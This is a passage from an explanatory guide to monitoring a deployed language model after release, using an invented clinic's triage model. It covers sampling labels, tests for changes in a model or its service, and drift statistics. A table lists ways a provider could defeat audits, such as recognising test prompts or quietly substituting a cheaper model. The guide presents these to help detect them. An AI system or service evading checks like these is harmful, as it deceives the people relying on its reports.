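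- Continual learning updates the model as new labels arrive. They object that it needs frequent labels and produces a model that keeps changing, which makes faults hard to trace.
- Bayesian change-point detection keeps a running probability that a change has occurred. They object that it needs well-founded prior probabilities, which clinics rarely have.
- Conformal methods check whether new cases still look interchangeable with old ones. They object that this assumption is fragile in hospitals, where cases from the same site or period resemble one another.

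The last objection also applies to their own tests. These tests require cases within each period to be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than interchangeability. An outbreak of flu, or a patient who writes four times in a week, violates both assumptions.

They also limit their argument to predictive models and leave language models for later work. The clinic can still use the two score tests, because its model gives one of two verdicts and each is right or wrong. To use the tests on drafted replies, the clinic would first need a grader it trusts.

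The most useful part of the proposal is to write down, before release, how large a fall the clinic will tolerate and what error rates it will accept. None of these objections affects that step, and the clinic could take it with any of the rival methods too.

### Why labels are hard to get

Labels often come late. If the label depends on whether the patient went to hospital, the clinic may have to wait weeks for the hospital's records. Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time. The choice can matter a great deal. In the dispute over Epic's sepsis model, for example, critics considered billing codes a poor definition of sepsis.

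Some cases may never get a label. Suppose the clinic's nurses read only the flagged messages carefully. In two different weeks, they might see this:

| | Urgent messages received | Flagged | Flagged and urgent | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets worse | 1,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 400 |
| Fewer patients are seriously ill | 750 | 1,525 | 600 | 150 |

The nurses see about 1,500 flags and 600 real emergencies in both weeks, although the model missed more than twice as many emergencies in the first week as in the second. Detecting this difference requires labels for unflagged messages.

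The system can also change the labels. Suppose a message is labelled "urgent" if the patient goes to hospital within three days. In one week, the model correctly flags 800 urgent messages, nurses see these patients the same day, and prompt treatment keeps 600 of them out of hospital. The model misses another 200 urgent messages, and all of those patients go to hospital. According to the labels, there were 400 urgent messages and the model caught 200. Its catch rate appears to be 50% instead of 80%, and only 12% of its flags appear correct instead of 47%. If the treatment had worked for all 800, the catch rate would appear to be zero. The hypothesis tests would show a fall in performance even though patients were getting better care.

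The error can also go the other way. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that later count as signs of sepsis. Dolin and colleagues leave the analysis of causes to future work, so their framework does not correct for either problem.

The clinic's best remedy is probably to have a nurse label each message by whether it called for same-day care, instead of using the outcome as the label. The nurse reads the message as it arrived, without seeing whether the model flagged it or what happened later. This is quick, and treatment can't alter the label. The label depends on the nurse's judgement, though, so the staff should still compare it with hospital records from the silent run, when the model could not yet affect treatment. Withholding a random share of flags during normal use would also give outcomes unaffected by the model, but no clinic could justify that for possible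 emergencies.

### Which messages a nurse should review

A random sample of 340 messages is enough to notice the fall in accuracy, but it contains only about 34 urgent ones. If the model caught 27 of those, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 63% to 90%. With 1,000 urgent messages a week, that interval corresponds to about 100 to 370 missed emergencies. Noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 137 urgent messages, which requires a random sample of about 1,370 messages.

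Stratified sampling means dividing the messages into groups and drawing a set number at random from each. Taking half the clinic's sample from flagged messages and half from unflagged ones, the obvious split, makes things worse. The sample then contains a larger number of urgent messages, about 84, but the model had flagged nearly all of them.

Dividing the unflagged messages into groups helps more. Suppose 800 of the 8,300 unflagged messages in a week mention symptoms on a watch list, such as chest pain or trouble breathing, and these 800 include 120 of the 200 missed emergencies. The staff can then sample this group more heavily and weight the results. If they sample 80 of the watch-list messages and find that 12 are urgent, they can estimate that 120 of the 800 are urgent.

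In triggered sampling, a nurse reviews a message because something happened, such as the patient writing again within a day. The table compares the methods for 340 messages from one week. The 90 in its last row is an assumption.

| How the staff choose the 340 messages | Missed emergencies they can expect to find | Standard error of the estimated weekly total of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7 | 76 |
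| 170 flagged, 170 unflagged | 4 | 98 |
| 40 flagged, 80 on the watch list, 220 other unflagged | 14 | 61 |
| After a trigger | 90 | No valid estimate |

Triggered sampling finds by far the most failures to learn from. But it can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how many missed emergencies set off no trigger. The count may also rise just because staff encourage patients to complain. One workshop attendee told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only if they are unhappy.

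The watch-list sample needs about a third fewer labels than a random one to estimate missed emergencies with the same precision. With these numbers, it also estimates accuracy slightly better. It depends on a good list, though, and the sample includes the 220 other messages to catch what the list leaves out. The clinic should use this sample for its estimates and review triggered cases separately.

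Dolin and colleagues also recommend active labelling, which means labelling the cases that staff can learn most from, often those where the model is least certain. They cite such methods that keep a statistical test valid. The approach works less well if the model is confidently wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' stated confidence on τ-bench predicted their failures no better than chance.

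### How often to look, and who must act

Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to monitor. Attendees asked whether the timing should follow the calendar or events, and suggested it might follow both. For the clinic, the schedule depends on how fast labels accumulate. If a nurse labels 85 messages a week, collecting 340 takes four weeks. A sudden fall to 84% could cause 2,000 extra mistakes before the staff have enough evidence, so they also need faster signals, even if those are cruder.

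Looking more often with an ordinary test is no solution. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms, repeated every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. (Anytime-valid methods avoid this.)

One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For each alarm, the plan should name a person with the authority to send all messages back to the nurses. These limits are invented, and a real clinic would base them on its silent run and on the harm a mistake can do.

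| What the staff watch | Limit | How often | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed lookups and unreadable answers | More than 1% of messages | Daily | Technical lead |
| Share of messages flagged | Outside the range seen in the silent run | Weekly | Head nurse |
| Accuracy on labelled messages | Evidence of a fall from 89% | Every 4 weeks | Head nurse |
| Urgent messages caught | Evidence of a fall from 80%, or a level below 70% | Every 12 weeks | Medical director |
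| Serious harm after a missed message | One case | At once | Medical director |
| New guideline, model version or source of messages | Any | At once | Medical director |

The staff measure the catch rate over twelve weeks because in that time they collect about 1,000 labels from the watch-list sample, roughly enough to notice a fall of 10 points.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires this monitoring to follow a plan and the plan to be part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance that includes a template.

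The duty's start date is less clear. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to December 2027 or August 2028. Those sections include Article 15 and the rules on what counts as high-risk. Article 72 is not in that chapter, and the amendment gives it no new date. Under *Article 113* as amended, the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert therefore treats the monitoring duty as already in force for AI in certain regulated products.

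There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft confirms the later dates. Second, the Act's exemption for older systems whose design does not change significantly also counts from those dates, not from August 2026. (Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Article 72 therefore seems more likely to apply from the later dates, but a cautious provider would have a plan ready now.

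Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guide to monitoring plans. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the guide recommends continuous tracking of indicators with automatic alerts, regular accuracy tests, training for the people who supervise the system, and a contingency plan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI medical devices. Dolin and colleagues report that its guidelines for software as a medical device emphasise continued evaluation in use, including statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance. They also cite a 2024 review that found post-release surveillance plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have unpublished plans.

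The EU duty falls on the provider, who may know little about how a system performs in use. Rao and colleagues cite the finding that developers of large models don't know how people use them unless the organisations that deploy the models monitor this and report back. In the invented example, the clinic has the messages, the nurses' labels and the hospital records. The supplier's contract should therefore specify which figures from this data the clinic will share, how often, and in what form, so that the supplier can monitor the system without receiving the patients' messages.

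## Check whether the model or its service has changed

If the invented clinic's weekly figures get worse, the staff can rerun stored test messages to help find out whether the service or the patients have changed. They send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers with those stored at release. Any change beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the model, its settings or its servers. It makes sense to do this check first, because it needs no new labels and could spare the staff weeks of studying their patients when the provider has changed a setting.

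### Three hundred fixed prompts

The clinic picks 300 of its test messages, 30 urgent and 270 routine. It stores the full text of each prompt, including the patient's record as it stood at the time, since a fresh lookup would change the input. The model got 267 right (89%) at release and gets 249 right (83%) today:

| | Right today | Wrong today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at release | 237 | 30 | 267 |
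| Wrong at release | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| All prompts | 249 | 51 | 300 |

Only the 42 verdicts that flipped show whether the model got worse. McNemar's test, a paired comparison from 1947, gives

z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of this test. If the model were as good as before, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and there would be only about a 0.4% chance that at least 30 of 42 flips would go from right to wrong.

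The number of flips also helps show whether something has changed. When the clinic's colleague repeated the original test, 12 of 1,000 verdicts flipped, or about 4 in 300. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, and 1.3% of the verdicts flipped. Changing the hardware or the inference software, which in theory should make no difference, flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. The clinic's 14% is far above these rates, so something has probably changed. These comparisons apply only at temperature 0, because at 0.3 about 20% of the verdicts on one benchmark flipped between runs.

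The staff can use the number of flips to judge whether the model has changed, but they need the direction of the flips to judge whether it has got worse. One way of compressing the Llama model flipped 8.7% of its verdicts without lowering its accuracy. Another flipped 9.0% and lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, a clear loss given the large number of questions.

With 300 prompts and a flip rate of 14%, the clinic has an 80% chance of noticing a fall of about 5 points, if it accepts a 5% false alarm rate. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points in a larger model, but they used 20,282 questions.

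They also suggest leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran the Llama model ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, and 5,604 questions never flipped. Leaving these out nearly halved the number of questions and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. The clinic could choose its prompts the same way, but the score on those prompts would no longer be comparable with the 89% score.

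Sending 300 prompts a week adds only 3% to the clinic's 10,000 messages. The staff should send them both directly to the provider and through the clinic's whole system. If only the answers from the whole system change, the fault is probably in the clinic's scaffold.

### Is the provider running the model it claims?

Right-or-wrong verdicts can miss a change in how a model writes, and many users have no labels. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. An auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the service and several from a reference, which can be the published model or the same service at an earlier date. The auditor then calculates

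D = (similarity of two reference answers) + (similarity of two service answers) − 2 × (similarity of one of each)

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. For longer answers, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. Suppose the model gives a one-word answer to an ambiguous message at temperature 1, and the answer is "urgent" 90% of the time in the reference and 60% of the time now. Two reference answers match 82% of the time, two new answers match 52% of the time, and a reference answer matches a new one 58% of the time, so D = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If nothing had changed, D would be close to zero. To estimate how large D could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time.

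With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models in simulations. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. Some differed as much as an entirely different model would. This does not prove that they were worse, because the distance was only moderately related to accuracy on programming tasks. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this.)

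A provider can defeat this test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that the test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually close to its 5% false-alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

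Zhu and colleagues propose a more sensitive test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service, typically generates 100 more with a trusted copy of the model, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them by probability. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely. This test beat Gao and colleagues' in most settings, but no method tested reliably detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check. The trusted copy uses the same random seed as the service, so it should choose nearly the same tokens. Both methods need a trusted copy, so the clinic cannot use them on a closed model it rents. It can use Gao and colleagues' test instead, with the answers it recorded at release as the reference.

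*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, found widespread model substitution. One service sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. Official services have less incentive to swap models, but differences can still occur. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) used a tool that continuously compares answers and accumulates evidence over time, and found large differences between providers of the same model.

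### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. The researchers followed 189 hosted models for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details, so nobody has confirmed these changes.

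Only 23% of the services they could reach returned probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method, B3IT, that needs only the text of the answer. It searches for short prompts to which a model gives different first words at temperature 0 because its top two tokens are almost tied. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives the same first word every time. They found such prompts for 78% of 131 hosted models. In an earlier trial, they monitored 53 models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

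The yearly costs below are for hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Right answers | 300 answers per check for the clinic | Recognise the prompts and treat them specially |
| Two-sample test | Reference answers | $146 a year | Use the cheaper model for only some requests |
| Rank-based test | A trusted copy of the model | About 100 local answers per prompt | Compress the model only slightly |
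| Token probabilities | A service that returns them | $0.14 a year | Stop returning them, store old ones, or refuse one-token requests |
| Near-tied prompts | A visible first word | $2.20 a year | Hide the start of the model's output, or recognise the prompts |

Some of these obstacles can arise without intent to deceive. In September 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 requests through the gateway OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output.

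The two cheapest methods detect changes too small to matter to patients, and neither shows whether the model got better or worse. The clinic could run one of them every hour and send its 300 fixed prompts whenever that method raises an alarm. The clinic should still send the 300 prompts every week, because some faults do not affect the first token.

### The degraded Claude answers of 2025

Even the company that runs the servers can take weeks to find a fault. Users began to complain about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

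- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
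- In late August, an update exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and an older workaround had hidden it.

About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had many bad answers while others had none. On Amazon's service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

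Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load.

The clinic's fixed prompts would have missed the routing error at first too. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, only two or three of the 300 prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, so the score would have fallen by less than a point even if all those answers had been wrong. In the worst hour, about 48 prompts would have gone to the wrong servers. The clinic would be more likely to catch such a fault if it spread its prompts over the week and over separate sessions.

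Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the other two changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens. It now checks for unexpected characters before release. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, but outsiders cannot verify this from the postmortem, although it is detailed and admits several failures.

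### Later complaints about coding tools

Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, made similar complaints that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun to use more tools and to run more sessions long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered performance. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in use. Repeating a fixed set of prompts would have helped to rule out that explanation.

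In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse although the model service behind it had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug began to delete the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. In April, a new instruction limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm from this instruction, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, had analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Fixed prompts sent directly to the model would have missed all three problems. Even prompts sent through Claude Code would have missed the deleted reasoning unless the test session had been idle for an hour.

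### When every right answer is "yes"

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse, and *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, seemed to confirm it. The researchers asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

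But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that how the model tended to answer had changed, and that the study gave no evidence that the model had lost ability.

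*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts over Time*, a later revision by Chen and his colleagues, tested GPT-4 on both primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. Narayanan and Kapoor probably reached a different conclusion because they left out non-primes with any factor below 30, while the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450. A different prompt might have restored the step-by-step reasoning, but for someone whose software relied on the old behaviour, the effect was much the same as a loss of ability.

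The clinic's fixed prompts include both urgent and routine messages, so the staff can check whether the model's habits have changed. Suppose the 42 flips divide like this:

| | At release | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged | 24 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Routine messages flagged | 27 of 270 | 49 of 270 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 83% |

The model now flags messages more readily. In a normal week, the nurses would get about 2,570 flags instead of 1,700. If the fixed set had contained only urgent messages, the model would have seemed to improve from 80% to 93%. Thirty urgent messages are too few to show that it catches more emergencies, but there is no sign here that it has become worse at telling urgent messages from routine ones. A small change to the prompt might restore the old balance.

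## Detect changes in the incoming data

Suppose the model gives the same answers to the invented clinic's 300 fixed prompts as it did at release, so the model and its service have probably not changed. But this week it flagged 2,400 of 10,000 messages as urgent (24%), compared with 170 of the 1,000 test messages (17%). Although nobody has labelled this week's messages, the staff can still test whether the messages have changed, and then try to work out what any change means for patients.

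### A stability index and a significance test disagree

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their borrowers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. The index compares the share of cases in each group:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the baseline and qᵢ is its share now. The clinic has two groups, flagged and unflagged messages:

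PSI = 0.07 × ln(0.24 / 0.17) − 0.07 × ln(0.76 / 0.83) = 0.024 + 0.006 = 0.03

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its customary limits to Lewis (1994). A value below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. By this rule, the clinic doesn't need to act.

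An ordinary test of two proportions gives

z = (0.24 − 0.17) / √(0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 10,000) ≈ 5.5

Chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in a million weeks, so by this rule something has almost certainly changed.

The two rules give different results because the customary limits don't depend on the number of cases. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that the proper limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. With the clinic's two groups and sample sizes, the index would exceed about 0.004 by chance in only 5% of weeks, and 0.03 is seven times that. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, had already objected that people use the customary limits without considering how often they give false alarms or miss changes.

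Potgieter and colleagues simulated both false alarms and missed changes. With 50 cases in ten groups, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of samples from a population that had not changed. With 500 cases, it almost never reached 0.25, even when the population had changed enough to give a true index of 0.1. The false alarms are a fault of the rule, but the missed changes are partly due to how the rule defines a change, since a true index of 0.1 is below its threshold of 0.25.

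A significance test has the opposite weakness, because with enough messages it will detect a change too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any group's share has moved by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose the clinic tolerates a change of up to 5 points. The 95% interval for the rise in flags is 4.5 to 9.5 points, so the clinic can't quite conclude that the rise exceeds its tolerance. Most of this uncertainty comes from the baseline of only 1,000 messages, which their method would treat as exact. A silent run before release would give the clinic a larger baseline.

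None of these calculations shows whether the change matters to patients.

### Tests for numbers, text and images

The flagged share is a single number, but a message also has a length, a time of arrival, a patient's age and, of course, its words. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in the old data and in the new data, and finds the largest gap:

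D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

The test needs the individual values from both periods, not just averages. With 1,000 old and 10,000 new messages, a gap of about 4.5 points is significant at the 5% level. But if the staff test 20 unrelated features at that level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 features, this raises the threshold to 6.1 points, so a 5-point gap in message length would no longer be significant.

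*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found the corrected KS test very suitable for detecting shifts in averages. The test can miss changes in how features combine. For example, if older patients begin to write the short messages and younger patients the long ones, age and length may each keep the same distribution. Dolin and colleagues prefer the related Anderson-Darling test where rare cases matter, because it better detects differences at the extremes.

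Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It measures whether cases from the same period resemble one another more than they resemble cases from the other period:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

The function k gives the similarity of two cases. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), where σ is the median distance between cases. Gao and colleagues' test of rented models has the same form but measures similarity by matching tokens. The staff can judge the result here by shuffling, as in that test.

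MMD requires all cases to be in a form that allows comparison, and it takes a lot of computation. Testing 1,000 old messages against 1,000 new ones means comparing about 2 million pairs, and ten times as many messages means a hundred times as many pairs. MMD also becomes less able to detect a change as the number of features grows, and it can miss a change in a small group of patients because it averages over all cases.

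Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The staff could take 1,000 messages from each period, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the other 1,000. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess:

H₀: accuracy = 0.5

H₁: accuracy > 0.5

At the 5% level, 527 right answers out of 1,000 are enough to conclude that the messages differ. The classifier can also show the staff which messages look most unlike the old ones. It needs more data than the other tests because half the sample goes into training, and it can rely on irrelevant clues. If every patient record includes the current year, the classifier could tell old messages from new ones perfectly by the year alone.

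The staff can also test the outputs of the model they are monitoring. If they have only its verdicts, they can use a chi-squared test, which compares the observed count O with the expected count E for each answer:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If the model has only two possible answers, this is essentially the test of proportions above. If it also gives a probability for each answer, the staff can run a KS test on the probabilities. These tests take little work because the outputs already exist, but they miss any change that doesn't affect the outputs. For example, if twice as many messages about infants arrive and the model doesn't use age, its outputs may look the same.

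For text and images, most of these tests need an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from each item so that similar items get similar lists. The staff can apply MMD or a classifier to the embeddings, or run a KS test on each number. Testing each number separately can still be practical for long lists, because with 1,000 numbers the Bonferroni correction raises the necessary gap from 4.5 to only about 7.6 points.

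*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the result depends on the embedding. An embedding that mainly captures the topic could place "I have chest pain" close to "my chest pain has gone". The clinic should also store the embedding model with the baseline, since a new version of the model could make all the messages appear to change at once.

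*ASK-NN* (2026) tested this approach by comparing embeddings of human-written and machine-written texts. The usual formula for the rate of false alarms was unreliable on these embeddings, but shuffling the texts between the two groups kept the rate close to its target. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares the entropy of texts, which measures how unpredictable they are to a language model, instead of their embeddings. It reports greater power than existing tests.

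### An early comparison on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then simulated changes to the images in use:

- adding random noise
- rotating, moving or enlarging images
- making small changes designed to fool the model
- removing some of the images of one class, which is a label shift
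- combining a change to the images with a change in the mix of classes

They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the images. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of several methods detected at the 5% significance level, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| What the method compares | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
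|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | KS with correction | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's final answers | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | KS with correction | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Guesses of "old" or "new" | Trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests on the model's probabilities did best overall. This surprised the researchers, because the theory behind the method assumes label shift, and most of the simulated changes were other kinds of shift. The trained classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but improved with more data.

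Tracking the clinic's share of flagged messages is a test on final answers, the kind of test that did worst with 1,000 or more images. A message with a 51% chance of being urgent gets the same verdict as one with a 99% chance, so the flagged share doesn't change when a message's probability rises from 51% to 99%. If the provider returns probabilities, the clinic should record them.

Small changes were hard to detect even with a lot of data. With 1,000 images, the best method detected the shift in 54% of cases when 10% of the images had changed and in 84% when all of them had. The removal of images of one class was also hard to detect, with a success rate of 40% at 1,000 images and 70% at 10,000.

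Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the old data showed 100 objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the model recognised the objects just as well. The tests even detected a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test sets, which people had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

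Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggest separating harmful from harmless shifts by labelling the cases that the trained classifier scores as most clearly new and checking the model's accuracy on them. This still needs some labels, though far fewer than a full check. Their comparison covered only images, which it treated as independent, and they left text, and data that arrives over time, for later work.

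### Shifts in real language-model traffic

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real requests to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared prompts from different months, user groups and locations in 192 settings, with 1,000 prompts on each side. One of their measures, MAUVE, compares embeddings and gives a score near 1 when two sets of text are alike.

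They also measured the effect on performance. For each setting, they trained one model on prompts from the original group and another on data that matched the new prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer to each new prompt.

| Prompts differ by | Average MAUVE | Model with matching data won | Model with original data won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
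| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of the same traffic scored 0.96 on average, so the prompts differed in all three cases. But the choice of measure mattered, because perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model) gave values close to those for random samples.

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but the 73% is the share of comparisons lost by the model with the original data, not a drop in accuracy. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

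By this measure, differences between user groups were slightly smaller than differences over time, but losses were about twice as frequent. This suggests that the size of a shift is a poor predictor of its harm. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the matching data in the tests over time also included older months, which made the two models more alike. Heavy users also often sent the same template repeatedly, so some of the matching models may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

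Testing a whole batch of traffic can reveal a change that no single request would. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) uses this idea to detect people who try to copy a model by sending it many questions. Each question may look innocent, so the method compares the embeddings of a window of requests with those of normal traffic. An alarm about the clinic's messages this week therefore doesn't identify any particular message as a problem.

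More recent work also confirms that a shift need not be harmful. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, object that tests for shifts raise alarms whether or not the model has become worse. Detectors that use labels to follow a model's errors can mislead too. In *What Changed?* (2026), the detectors that the researchers could calibrate to avoid false alarms on unchanged data still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. These alarms implied that the model needed retraining, although the right answer for each input had stayed the same.

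### Estimate the share of urgent messages without labels

Under one strong assumption, the clinic can use the flagged share to estimate the true rate of the condition as well as to raise an alarm. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from X-rays. At first, about 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and the model predicts it in about the same share. Months later, the model predicts it in 5% of patients, and the doctors want to know the true rate.

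Suppose the change is a pure label shift, so that urgent messages look the same as before and so do routine ones. The model then still flags 80% of urgent messages and 10% of routine ones. If p is the new share of urgent messages,

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24

0.7p = 0.14

p = 0.20

The share of urgent messages has risen from 10% to 20%. As in the earlier example of label shift, accuracy is then 88%, but missed emergencies double to 400 a week.

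The stability index's limit of 0.1 is lax here. By the same calculation, the index would reach that limit only when the model flagged about 30% of messages. By then, 29% of messages would be urgent and the clinic would be missing about 580 emergencies a week.

For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues write the relation as

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Here ŷ is the model's answer and y the right one. The test set gives p(ŷ | y), the new messages give q(ŷ), and solving the equations gives q(y), the new share of each class. The method makes three assumptions:

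- Each class still looks the same, which is the definition of label shift.
- The test data include every class that occurs in use.
- The model's answers distinguish the classes. If the clinic's model flagged 17% of urgent messages and 17% of routine ones, the flagged share would stay at 17% whatever the value of p.

The model doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased, although a better one gives a more precise estimate. For the clinic, the 95% interval for p is about 17% to 23%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the test set, which has only 100 urgent messages for estimating the 80% rate and 900 routine ones for estimating the 10% rate. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the label shift assumption is wrong.

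### Another explanation for the same flags

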